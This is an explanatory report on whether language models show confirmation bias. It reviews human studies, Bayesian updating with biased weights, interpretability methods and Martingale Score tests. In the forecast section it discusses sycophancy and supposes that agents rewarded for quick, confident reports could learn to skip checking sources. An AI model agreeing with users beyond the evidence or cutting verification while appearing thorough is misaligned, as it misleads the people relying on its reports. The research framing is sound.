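# Do language models weigh evidence in belief-consistent ways, and through which mechanism?

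## The question and its three possible answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give evidence more credit when it agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. People now often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what a set of studies or search results shows overall. A model may lean toward one answer before it reads the documents. Researchers can test whether that leaning changes how much weight the model gives each one, and most of the tests date from 2025 and 2026.

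Suppose a model, given no studies in its prompt, assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that smaller classes raise pupils' test scores. It then reads two studies that used the same method and followed the same number of schools for three years. One found higher scores in small classes, and the other found lower scores by the same margin. Because the studies are equally strong and point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the model should stay at 0.8 rather than move toward 0.5.

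The probability of a claim before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. The proper measure of a study's weight is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. *Belief-consistent weighing* means giving evidence that agrees with a prior belief more weight than its likelihood ratio warrants, or giving evidence that disagrees less. Suppose a model starts at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a claim, then reads one study that should multiply the odds by 3 and another that should divide them by 3. The odds should rise to 12 to 1 and return to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If the model gives the unfavourable study half its weight on the logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, it divides by about 1.7 instead of 3. It ends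 near 7 to 1 and reports 0.87, although the two studies should have cancelled out.

In a written answer, the tilt would probably show in the wording before it showed in the number. The model might praise the favourable study for following schools "for three full years" and criticise the unfavourable one because it "covered only three years". An experimenter can check for this by swapping the findings while keeping the methods the same. If the criticism of the short follow-up moves to the other study, the finding caused it. Swapping the order of the studies would also help, since a model may favour whichever study comes last.

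### What counts as a model's belief

In this report, saying that a model "believes" something means that it has a measurable disposition to give a claim a certain probability or answer, and implies nothing about inner experience. An experimenter can measure this disposition by asking the model for a probability, comparing the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false" as its next word, or asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers. These methods can give different results. A model might write "about 60 percent" and still pick "true" nearly every time when it has to choose. An experiment that measures the prior with one method and the posterior with another can therefore appear to show a change in belief when none occurred.

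Models are convenient subjects because a model with fixed weights and no active memory feature starts every conversation from the same state. An experimenter can measure its prior in one conversation and show it the evidence in another, in either order, as often as the budget allows. This is harder with people, who may still be influenced by a study they have already read. When a model's answer changes in response to text in the prompt, the change is called *in-context updating*, and it doesn't last beyond the conversation.

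The leaning can come from five sources. The most obvious is training, since the model has absorbed thousands of pages about schooling and can repeat what it absorbed without being given a document. The second is the model's own earlier answer, if it has already written "yes, smaller classes help" in the same conversation. The third is an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an *anchor*. If a prompt mentions form number 85 and then asks for a probability, the model's estimate may drift upward. The fourth is a hint from the user about which answer would please them. The fifth is an identity assigned by the business that runs the chatbot, which may have instructed the model to answer as the head of a teachers' union.

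It matters which of these is at work, because they don't all deserve the same weight. What a model learned in training includes real evidence, so the model may be right to rely on it when a single study reports an odd result. The form number contains no evidence about schools. An earlier answer adds nothing to the grounds it was based on. A user's opinion is some evidence if the user knows about schools, and very little otherwise. The union identity carries no information about class sizes, but it does bring a stake in the outcome, because a union head would like the claim to be true.

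### Expectation, avoidance or neither

Seth Herd worked on the brain basis of cognitive biases in a US intelligence research programme and moved to AI alignment in 2022. In an online discussion of which biases do the most damage, Herd described two ways people come to favour what they already believe.

The milder mechanism is association, in which considering a hypothesis makes the facts that fit it easier to recall than the facts that don't. A commenter who replied to Herd preferred to describe this in terms of attention, saying that expectation shapes how people process information, so confirming evidence stands out more and therefore influences them more. This report calls the idea *expectation-driven salience*. It doesn't require wanting the claim to be true, so a pessimist is as susceptible to it as an optimist.

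The commenter also found this idea odd, because one would expect a brain to prioritise surprising information, which has the most to teach. A reader who expects small classes to work should therefore be especially likely to notice the unfavourable class-size study. The commenter found Herd's idea of weaker links to contrary evidence plausible but still wanted to know why the links would be weaker. Part of the answer may be that people can notice evidence without giving it much weight. A reader can spot the unwelcome result at once and then use the extra attention to look for flaws in it, as people with strong political views do in experiments. But this explanation is a problem for the salience hypothesis, because it makes the contrary evidence the salient evidence, and something other than salience must then explain why that evidence counts for less.

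Herd thought the other route, *motivated avoidance*, was stronger. A person briefly senses that a piece of evidence might lead to admitting a mistake and rechecking every belief that rested on it. This feels slightly unpleasant, and their attention shifts to something else, often before they have considered the evidence at all. In the later *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd traces this to the way brains learn from reward. Correct answers are rewarding on average, but so are answers that a person or their peers like, and the brain mixes its predictions of the two.

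*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar account but emphasises behaviour more. Finding out whether a political programme worked involves choosing which sources to check, how closely to look, and how far to update on each contrary fact. If reward influences these choices even slightly, a person can learn not to check.

The two routes are usually hard to tell apart because people choose their beliefs partly for comfort, so they mostly expect what they want. The routes lead to different predictions when someone expects a result they don't want. For example, a school treasurer may be convinced that small classes work but dread that conclusion because the extra teachers would wreck the budget. Expectation-driven salience predicts that the treasurer will give too much weight to a study favouring small classes, while motivated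 avoidance predicts too little. An experiment can distinguish the hypotheses by creating this conflict in a person or a prompt, but not if the expected conclusion is always the welcome one.

It is also possible that neither is responsible. Herd came to give more weight to other causes while researching *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. Readers with different priors may judge the same study differently. They may also discount a source they associate with the opposing side, or reinterpret new evidence to fit their other beliefs. Herd considers each of these locally rational, but only under shaky assumptions about how trustworthy one's own side is.

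For a language model, there are more mundane explanations for an apparent tilt towards prior beliefs. The model may favour the longer or later document, follow an instruction to stay consistent, or continue a text about class sizes as a human columnist would. There may also be no tilt to explain. Some models could weigh evidence about right, and others could err in the opposite direction, abandoning a well-founded prior because of one contrary paragraph.

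A final answer also reveals little about where a tilt came in. It can enter while the model reads a document, when it rates the document's quality, or when it turns the rating into a new probability. In *agents*, models that run their own searches over many steps, it can also enter when the model chooses what to look for or decides to stop. An agent could weigh every page it opened perfectly and still reach a one-sided conclusion, because it searched for "benefits of small classes" and stopped after the third result. Herd argues that each stage of people's thinking feeds the next, so distortions that look modest in a single laboratory task can multiply over a long piece of reasoning.

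### How a model reads, and how to look inside

All of this needs some translation before it applies to a language model. A model splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer contains several *attention heads*. For each token, a head computes how much information to take from that token and each earlier one, then copies information in those proportions. Another step in the layer then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current language models use some version of this design, which is called the *transformer*.

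An attention head's proportions add up to one, so a head that draws more on the favourable study must draw less on everything else. These proportions don't directly measure salience, because a head can draw heavily on a passage and copy across something that makes no difference to the answer. Tokens draw only on what comes before them, so a user's opinion can affect how the model encodes a study only if the opinion comes first. An opinion that comes afterwards can still change how the model judges the study, but not how it encodes it. A leaning from training can act at every token because it is in the model's weights.

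*Activation patching* tests whether a particular part of a model causes an output. The experimenter writes two prompts that differ only in whether the user favours or opposes small classes, then runs the model on the first and records the output of each attention head. The experimenter then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing one head's output with the recording from the first run. If the answer shifts toward the first run's answer, that head helps carry the user's opinion to the output.

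The size of a patch's effect can be measured as the share of the gap between the two prompts that it closes. If the prompts yield log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) of 2.0 and 0.5 for the claim, a patch that raises 0.5 to 1.7 closes four fifths of the gap. A null result is harder to interpret, because other heads sometimes compensate for the one the experimenter changed. A successful patch doesn't explain why the model learned to route the opinion that way, but it can help distinguish a bias that changes how the model encodes the study from one that leaves the encoding unchanged and shifts the answer at the end.

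After its first round of training, a model has only learned to predict the next token of a vast body of text, and nothing in it yet resembles wanting. Developers then put it through *post-training*. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's weights so that it produces answers with high predicted scores. Some developers have an AI do the comparing, guided by a written set of principles. If raters tend to prefer answers that side with them, the adjusted model will tend to side with its users. Post-training is therefore the most likely source of something like a preference for certain conclusions. This suggests comparing the same model before and after post-training, since a bias that post-training caused should be weaker or missing beforehand.

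### Herd's forecast for language models

When reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ were new, Herd predicted that language-model agents would show less motivated reasoning than people, because they don't choose their thoughts by a rough running estimate of how rewarding each will be, and they lack the pride, competitiveness and shame that make avoidance so strong in people. Herd thought they might still show traces of motivated reasoning, because they learned from text by people who had linked their beliefs together for comfort. Herd also expected some ordinary confirmation bias, because language probably encodes the same associations that make confirming evidence easier for people to think of.

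Herd identified *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user more than the user's evidence warrants, as the nearest counterpart to human motivation. People lean toward what they would like to be true, whereas a model after post-training leans toward what the raters or the written principles rewarded. Because this bias serves someone else's interest, the model would have to estimate how much its training had favoured a given conclusion in reply to a given prompt in order to correct it, which is difficult. Herd suggested a blunter remedy for answers that matter enough to justify the extra work, in which a script makes the agent go back and consider as much evidence against its conclusion as it considered in favour.

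The forecast's weakest assumption is that these agents don't directly maximise anything. Herd doubted that developers would train whole agents end to end, and cited R1 and QwQ as reasons for hope. The person questioning Herd thought this was backwards, because those models presumably owed their abilities to a great deal of end-to-end training. The objection seems right. Reinforcement learning that scores only the finished task also shapes the intermediate steps, including how many sources an agent opens and whether it looks for problems. An agent rewarded for prompt, confident reports could learn not to check, much as the Astral Codex Ten essay supposes people do, but without any unpleasant feeling. The questioner also worried that if the scripted remedy's extra checking lowered an agent's score, training would discourage it.

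Herd offered the forecast as a guess and wondered whether anyone had measured either bias in language models separately from sycophancy. This is difficult because a user's stated opinion gives the model both a reason to expect the claim to be true and a reason to please the user.

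## How people weigh evidence for and against their beliefs

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment much like the class-size one, but with students instead of a model and the death penalty instead of class sizes. The researchers asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they supported the death penalty, whether they believed it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their position. They then invited back 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose answers were strong and consistent.

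Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it didn't. The studies also used different methods. One method compared murder rates before and after 14 states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states in which only one state per pair had it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, and which finding came first.

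Each student first read a card that gave only a study's result and reported, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their views. They then read a longer description with data, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. Next, they rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and again reported any change in their views. They then repeated these steps for the other study.

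Both sides preferred the study that agreed with them. Lord and colleagues called this *biased assimilation*, judging evidence that agrees with one's beliefs to be better than equally good evidence that disagrees. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) report repeating the procedure with 118 online participants in 2014 and finding gaps of about the same size. The table gives the average ratings of how well each study was done.

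| | 1979: study finding deterrence | 1979: study finding none | 2014: study finding deterrence | 2014: study finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Opponents in the 1979 experiment rated the study they agreed with just below the midpoint and the one they disagreed with well below it. They showed their preference by criticizing the second study more harshly rather than praising the first.

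### Asking people how much they changed

Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports to measure belief change, which the ratings alone don't show. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two sides further apart, which psychologists call *attitude polarization*.

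When the students had seen only the results, both groups reported moving with the evidence, though unevenly. The deterrence result moved supporters 1.3 points in favour, and the contrary result moved them 0.7 points against. Opponents moved 0.4 points in favour and 0.9 against. After reading the methods and the objections, however, supporters said that even the study finding no deterrence had made them more favourable, by 0.7 points. Opponents likewise said that the deterrence study had made them less favourable. The objections probably gave both groups a reason to discount the result they disliked. This sequence is less clear in the 2014 data, because supporters in that experiment reported almost no movement toward the contrary result even before they read the objections.

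Self-reported change is a doubtful measure. To answer accurately, a person has to remember an earlier attitude, compare it with the present one and work out what the study contributed. Someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may instead answer the easier question of whether the study was any good. Saying "It made me surer that I was right" can simply be a way to express contempt for it. Researchers can instead ask the same attitude question before and after the reading and subtract the first answer from the second. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the replications that measured change this way found polarization.

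They also criticised the original for having no comparison group. Every student in 1979 read both studies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of thinking about the death penalty for a while. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, suspected that most of the effect came from the thinking. They found that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not many. Others who look polarized started out neutral and merely settled on a position.

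Guess and Coppock randomly assigned each participant two reports on the death penalty. Each report found that the death penalty deterred crime, found that it raised crime, or was inconclusive, and the two could be paired in any combination. With the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, there were 686 participants. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, those who read two reports finding deterrence ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two reports finding that it raised crime. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved in the same direction but by less, 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

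Two further experiments tested gun control and the minimum wage. The gun-control evidence had little effect on a national sample of 2,122 people, who took part soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. The clearest change was among supporters of stricter laws, who became 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to support them after reading evidence against them. In the minimum-wage experiment, supporters of a higher wage who watched two videos against it named a minimum wage about $1.70 lower than those who saw one video from each side. Of the 24 effects Guess and Coppock estimated across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence and 11 were statistically significant. As they acknowledge, an average can still hide a few people who moved against the evidence, but such people seem unlikely to be common.

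These results are strong evidence against *backlash*, in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief, but much weaker evidence against belief-consistent weighing. A reader who gives a claim a probability of 0.8, then reads a contrary study that should divide the odds by 3, should fall to 0.57. A biased reader who gives the study half its weight in log odds falls to 0.70. Both move in the direction of the evidence, so a test that measures only direction can't distinguish them.

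The size of belief changes could help show whether people weigh evidence in a biased way, but the limited range of the scale makes these changes hard to interpret. In the death-penalty experiment, each unfavourable report lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each favourable one raised it by 0.12. Opponents also moved more in response to reports that contradicted them. A supporter who starts at six out of seven has little room to rise, so this pattern doesn't show that people overweight contrary evidence. An unbiased reader who starts at a probability of 0.8 would gain 0.12 from a favourable study that multiplies the odds by 3, and lose 0.23 from an equally strong unfavourable one. The experiment's figures fit an unbiased reader better than a heavily biased one, but the estimates are noisy and nobody knows how points on an attitude scale correspond to probabilities.

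People can therefore dislike evidence and still learn from it. Alan Gerber and Donald Green made this point in 1999, and Coppock (2019) develops it at book length in *Persuasion in Parallel*. In one example, Democrats and Republicans read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. The two groups started far apart, but both moved between half a point and a full point toward the proposal on a seven-point scale. Coppock claims that people of all political views respond to information in the same direction and by similar, usually small, amounts.

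Biased ratings of arguments may still affect how far beliefs move. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) had 124 students rate arguments on political and social issues, including animal testing and school uniforms. The students gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with, yet one-sided sets of arguments moved opinion toward the side the arguments supported, and mixed sets did not change the average opinion. But the higher a student rated an argument, the further that student's opinion moved toward it. If people systematically underrate contrary arguments, they may move toward them less than they should. The link between ratings and opinion change is only a correlation, however, and the causation could run the other way, since people tend to give a good rating to an argument that has already persuaded them.

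### Scrutiny and the choice of what to read

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found some polarization in students' views on gun control and affirmative action even with a better measure of change, which was to ask the same attitude questions before and after. In one task, the students rated arguments for and against a policy after being told to set their feelings aside and be fair. They still rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They spent a few seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with. When they wrote down their thoughts, many were counterarguments to these, while they left most of the arguments they agreed with unchallenged.

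In another task, the students chose which arguments to read. Each argument was hidden behind a label naming the party or pressure group that had supplied it, so a student could guess its side before opening it. Politically knowledgeable students in particular opened more arguments from their own side. Attitudes became more extreme among students with strong views and among those who knew most about politics. Some of this shift came after students had chosen their own reading, so not all of it is evidence of biased weighing. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that polarization can arise even when people evaluate the same evidence without bias.

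People also scrutinise unwelcome news about themselves. Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, told participants that a saliva test with a paper strip would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would change colour if they had the deficiency, and others that it would change colour if they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Participants who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate.

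This is close to a pure test of motivated avoidance, because every participant looked at the same blank strip and only its meaning differed. But participants who got bad news kept watching the strip, hoping it would change, rather than looking away. Expectation could also explain their behavior, since someone who feels well has reason to expect a healthy result, and an unexpected result deserves a second look. Separating motivation from expectation would require participants who, like the school treasurer, expected the result they dreaded.

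The best summary of how people choose what to read is a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues (2009), *Feeling validated versus being correct*. It pooled the results of experiments that offered people a choice between information supporting their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information challenging them. People preferred supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* counts 91 studies in the meta-analysis and equates the effect to seeking 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one.

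The preference for agreeing information was stronger among people who were committed to their belief or closed-minded. It was weaker among people who had just received support for their belief and among those who were confident that they were right. Expectation alone would predict a stronger preference among confident people, because they most strongly expect evidence to agree with them. A motive to defend the belief fits the results better, because people who already feel secure have less to defend. The preference reversed when opposing information would help people with something they were trying to do.

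### Whether the bias needs a wish

*The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the classic account of how wishes affect reasoning, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with an accuracy goal work harder and choose the methods they think best suited to the question. People who want a particular conclusion choose the methods most likely to produce it, but they can believe it only if they can construct a justification that looks reasonable. For example, a supporter of capital punishment can't simply ignore a study of ten pairs of states that finds no deterrence, but can decide that the sample is too small.

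Kunda's account would explain why objections seemed to matter so much in the 1979 study, since they gave participants a ready justification. It also predicts more bias when the evidence is ambiguous, because ambiguity makes a plausible justification easier to find.

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer an explanation that doesn't require people to want a particular conclusion. They model a judgment as a network of linked ideas. Each idea has a level of *activation*, which represents how strongly the person holds it, and each link is positive if the two ideas fit together and negative if they conflict. Activation spreads along the links in both directions until the network settles into the most coherent state it can reach. To measure coherence, they multiply together the two activations and the link's weight for each linked pair, add up the products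 and halve the total. Coherence is higher when strongly held ideas support each other and lower when they conflict.

Their simplest example is a word in which smudges make every letter ambiguous. The first letter could be B or D, the second E or F, and the third D or B. Readers see "bed" because it is the only combination that makes an English word, and they then use the word to identify the letters. This backward step from conclusion to evidence usually makes reading possible, but in the death-penalty experiment it would be a bias. A student who firmly believed in deterrence would become more confident that the agreeing study was sound and less confident that the contrary one was, and would experience this as an honest judgment of quality.

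In 1999, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gave participants a libel case with six disputed points. When participants judged the points separately, before they knew about the case, their opinions on most of them were unrelated. After they decided the case, their opinions became consistent with their verdicts. For example, the correlation between their views on causation and their views on a legal analogy went from −0.30 to 0.53. Participants had no stake in the case and no verdict in mind when they began. So people can interpret evidence to fit a conclusion even when they had no initial preference for it.

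However, wishes can enter the same network. In another experiment, participants judged whether a student had cheated in an exam. Some learned that a drunk driver had killed the student's brother, which has no bearing on cheating. They became more inclined to acquit and also read the facts of the case as more favourable to the student. Simon and Read treat sympathy as one more source of activation, so their theory can explain distortion by a wish as readily as distortion by a prior belief. The theory undermines the argument that a distorted reading must come from a wish, but it doesn't show that wishes have no effect.

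Coherence also differs from expectation-driven salience because a coherence shift can occur without anything standing out. A person can attend equally to both studies and still understand them differently, so this mechanism is a serious candidate for the "neither" answer.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review this dispute in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and conclude that the evidence is much better for some stages of thinking than for others. People remember information that agrees with their beliefs slightly better, but the effect is small and varies between studies. They also tend to choose such information, though there are many exceptions. Both findings are hard to interpret because people may also study the other side's arguments to rebut them. Biased rating of evidence is the clearest and most studied effect.

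Researchers disagree more about the final step, in which people revise their beliefs using evidence they have already judged. Several experiments found that people update more on welcome information than on unwelcome information, but critics argue that this pattern could be a statistical artefact of the experiments' designs. Others have proposed that wishes affect belief only through how people select and judge evidence. That would fit the experiments in which people rated contrary evidence harshly but still shifted their beliefs toward it.

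Separating wishes from beliefs is just as hard. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 attempt by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto, who asked participants separately whether a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of an invented study. Only some participants knew the study's result. Beliefs and preferences both contributed to the bias in participants' judgments. But the experimenters measured these beliefs and preferences without manipulating them, so either could have shaped the other before the experiment.

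An experiment that changes the motive gives firmer evidence. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) had some participants affirm a source of self-worth unrelated to capital punishment. Those participants were then more open to evidence against their views on it. The exercise contained no information about deterrence, so it shouldn't have changed what anyone expected a study to find. It probably made being wrong less threatening. Identity therefore seems to be part of the cause in people, though the result doesn't show how much.

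### Considering the opposite

Lord and Lepper returned to the death-penalty studies in 1984 with Elizabeth Preston, in *Considering the Opposite*. They gave one group of participants the original instructions and asked a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told a third group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the study the same rating if it had produced the opposite result.

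Participants who were asked to be fair still favoured the agreeing study about as much as people given the original instructions did, and they too said that the evidence had made their views more extreme. The procedure removed both effects. Attitude change was again self-reported, so the finding about ratings is more secure than the one about attitudes. Another experiment in the same paper tested how people check a first impression of someone's personality. Materials that brought the opposite personality to mind also reduced the bias more than an appeal to fairness did.

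These results suggest that readers can be biased even when they try to be fair, as does the bias that Taber and Lodge found despite instructing participants to be fair. A supporter who has found a real weakness in the contrary study doesn't feel biased, because the weakness is there. But the supporter hasn't checked whether the same weakness would have mattered in a study with the opposite result. Unlike an instruction to be fair, the procedure prompts that check.

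This favours explanations in which people fail to think of the alternative over those in which they avoid it. If people avoided the thought of being wrong because it was so unpleasant, we would expect them to resist the exercise or do it badly, and they did neither. Kunda's theory fits the result better than avoidance does, because someone who admits that a flaw wouldn't have bothered them in a welcome study can no longer use that flaw to justify rejecting an unwelcome one, though they may still want to reject it.

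## Telling biased weighing from proper use of a prior

Two people can rate the same study differently without either making a mistake. Someone with good reason to expect one result also has reason to doubt a study that reports the opposite. People on both sides of the death-penalty debate gave low ratings to studies they found unwelcome, but this alone doesn't show that they weighed those studies badly. To show that, an experimenter has to work out what a reader who made no errors would have concluded from the same prior and evidence.

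### Bayes' rule with two weights

On the logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

*posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)*

The last term is positive for evidence supporting the claim and negative for evidence against it, and it doesn't depend on the prior. A supporter and an opponent who agree about a study's likelihood ratio should therefore move by the same amount on this scale, however far apart they start.

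A biased reader multiplies the last term by a weight, which is *a* when the evidence agrees with the reader's leaning and *d* when it disagrees:

*posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + (a or d) × log(likelihood ratio)*

Both weights are 1 for a reader who follows Bayes' rule. Belief-consistent weighing means that *a* is above 1, *d* is below 1, or both.

In the example of the two opposed class-size studies, a reader with a prior of 0.8 starts at 1.39 in log-odds, and each study has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is worth 1.10. If both studies get a weight of 1, they cancel and belief stays at 0.8. If the agreeing study gets a weight of 1.2 and the opposing one 0.6, the favourable study adds 1.32 and the unfavourable one subtracts 0.66, which leaves the reader at 2.05, or a probability of about 0.885. For a reader who starts at 0.2, the unfavourable study is the agreeing one, so the same weights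 lower belief to about 0.115. The gap between the two readers grows from 0.60 to 0.77.

An experimenter who shows a reader two opposed studies can measure only the difference between their weights. A reader who gives every study half its proper weight also ends at 0.8, so measuring the weights themselves requires showing single studies too. The opposed studies must also be equally strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. So if the study that agrees with the reader's belief is the weaker one, it will seem to get extra weight for a reason unrelated to that belief.

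For readers with mild opinions, the order of the studies also affects the final belief, which it would not do under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone starts at 0.6 and gives agreeing studies a weight of 1.2 and disagreeing ones 0.6. If they read the favourable study first, they end at 0.74 after both. If they read the unfavourable study first, they fall to 0.44 and lean the other way, so the favourable study now counts as disagreeing and only brings them back to 0.6.

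### When a low rating is rational

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and then hears a report about it from a source of unknown quality. Half the time, the source knows the truth and reports it. Otherwise, it flips a coin to decide what to report. The probability of a favourable report is then 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, so each report, favourable or unfavourable, has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the conclusion it supports.

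A source can disagree with the claim either because the claim is false and the source knows it, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or because the source flipped a coin that came up against the claim, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After a disagreeing report, the chance that the source knew the truth is therefore 0.05 out of 0.30, or 0.17. After an agreeing report, it is 0.45 out of 0.70, or 0.64. The reader should therefore rate a disagreeing source much lower, and an experimenter who looked only at ratings would call this biased assimilation. But the reader's belief in the claim still updates correctly, from 0.9 down to 0.75 after a disagreeing report or up to 0.96 after an agreeing one.

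The reader makes a mistake if they then use their revised opinion of the source to weigh the same report again. A report from a source that knows the truth with probability *r* has a likelihood ratio of (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). This ratio is only 1.4 for the disagreeing report, where *r* is 0.17, and 4.6 for the agreeing one, where *r* is 0.64. The disagreeing report now lowers belief to 0.87 instead of 0.75. In terms of the weights above, *a* is 1.39 and *d* is 0.31, which is a large confirmation bias even though the reader has no preferred conclusion and has overlooked no evidence.

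In 1979, Lord and colleagues argued that it is reasonable to interpret new evidence in the light of old knowledge, but objected to using evidence discounted in this way to support the belief that had justified the discount. Gerber and Green expressed the idea as a formula twenty years later. In their example, a politician's supporters shrink any evidence of corruption by a fixed factor before applying Bayes' rule.

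*Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error that doesn't involve counting any report twice. The reader it models updates correctly on each report, revising beliefs about the claim and the source together. These beliefs then depend on each other, because if the claim later proved false, a source that had supported it would look less reliable. Tracking all such dependencies is infeasible, since 300 yes-or-no questions have about 10^90 combinations of answers, while treating each question separately takes only 600 numbers. So the reader keeps one number for the claim and one for the source, and forgets between reports how each depended on the other.

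The error is small at first and grows. In the simulations, a reliable source is right 75 percent of the time and an unreliable one 50 percent. The reader starts with a belief of 0.8 in the claim and no opinion on which kind of source is speaking. Five reports from one source supporting the claim should raise belief to 0.97, but the forgetful reader reaches 0.99, which makes the odds more than three times what they should be. If a second source then sends five reports against the claim, belief should return to 0.8. The forgetful reader stays at 0.97 because it judged the second source unreliable early on. A forgetful reader who starts at 0.2 and gets the same ten reports in the same order ends near 0.13. The two readers polarize even though they began with the same opinions about the sources. Without the forgetting, readers in this kind of model polarize only if they also disagree beforehand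 about which sources to trust.

The same error can bias the search for evidence. A reader who chooses sources by how much they expect to learn will prefer a source that shares their view, because it has come to look more reliable.

Pilgrim and colleagues cite evidence from a simulated presidential election that David Redlawsk ran with human participants in 2002. Participants who judged the candidates as they went along liked their favourite better after reading something negative. Those told to remember the information and prepare to justify their choice liked their favourite less. Redlawsk attributed this difference to the second group's motive to be accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to memory, since people who still have all the reports in mind can weigh them together. The instructions changed both motive and memory, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The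 memory explanation could be tested in language models by showing them the same documents either all at once or one at a time, asking for a verdict after each in the second case. An agent that keeps notes of its verdict on each website is in much the same position as a person who has forgotten the individual reports.

A low weight is hard to interpret because it may reflect distrust of the source rather than bias. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove that a broad class of people who seem to break Bayes' rule are equivalent to people who follow it but don't fully trust the information they get. An experimenter who doesn't know how far a model trusts a source therefore can't say what the model should conclude. To address this, the experimenter can state the source's reliability in the prompt, for example that it is right three times in four. If the model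 accepts that statement and still gives less weight to reports that disagree with its belief, distrust no longer explains the difference.

### Predictable changes of belief

Another approach avoids likelihood ratios altogether. It rests on the *martingale property*, which says that a reader who follows Bayes' rule can't expect to move in a particular direction:

*expected posterior = prior*

Before opening a class-size study, a reader with a prior of 0.8 expects a favourable result with a probability of 0.65. That result would raise the reader's belief to 0.923, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.571. The average, 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571, is still 0.8, because unfavourable results are less likely but move the reader proportionally further. For the biased reader with weights of 1.2 and 0.6, the average posterior is 0.845, so anyone who knew this reader's prior could predict a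 rise. If the prior were 0.2, they could predict an equal fall.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models, and report widespread entrenchment. They collect a prior and a posterior on many questions and fit a straight line:

*posterior − prior = slope × prior + constant + error*

The slope should be zero. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, meaning that high priors tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A negative slope indicates overreaction, meaning that beliefs tend to move back from the extremes. The biased reader, measured at priors of 0.2 and 0.8, has a slope of 0.15.

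Overreaction can also come from underweighting the prior rather than overweighting the evidence. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) model people who give their prior too little weight, and find that their beliefs are too moderate on average. Such people can lose confidence after reading evidence that supports their belief. For example, someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9, counts only half of the prior log-odds, and then reads a weak favourable study with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 ends at 0.82.

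Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare two quantities over a whole series of beliefs. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes from each belief to the next. *Uncertainty reduction* is *p*(1 − *p*) for the first belief minus *p*(1 − *p*) for the last. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule the two are equal on average, and the difference between them, movement minus reduction, is the excess movement:

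*excess movement = sum of squared changes − [first p(1 − p) − last p(1 − p)]*

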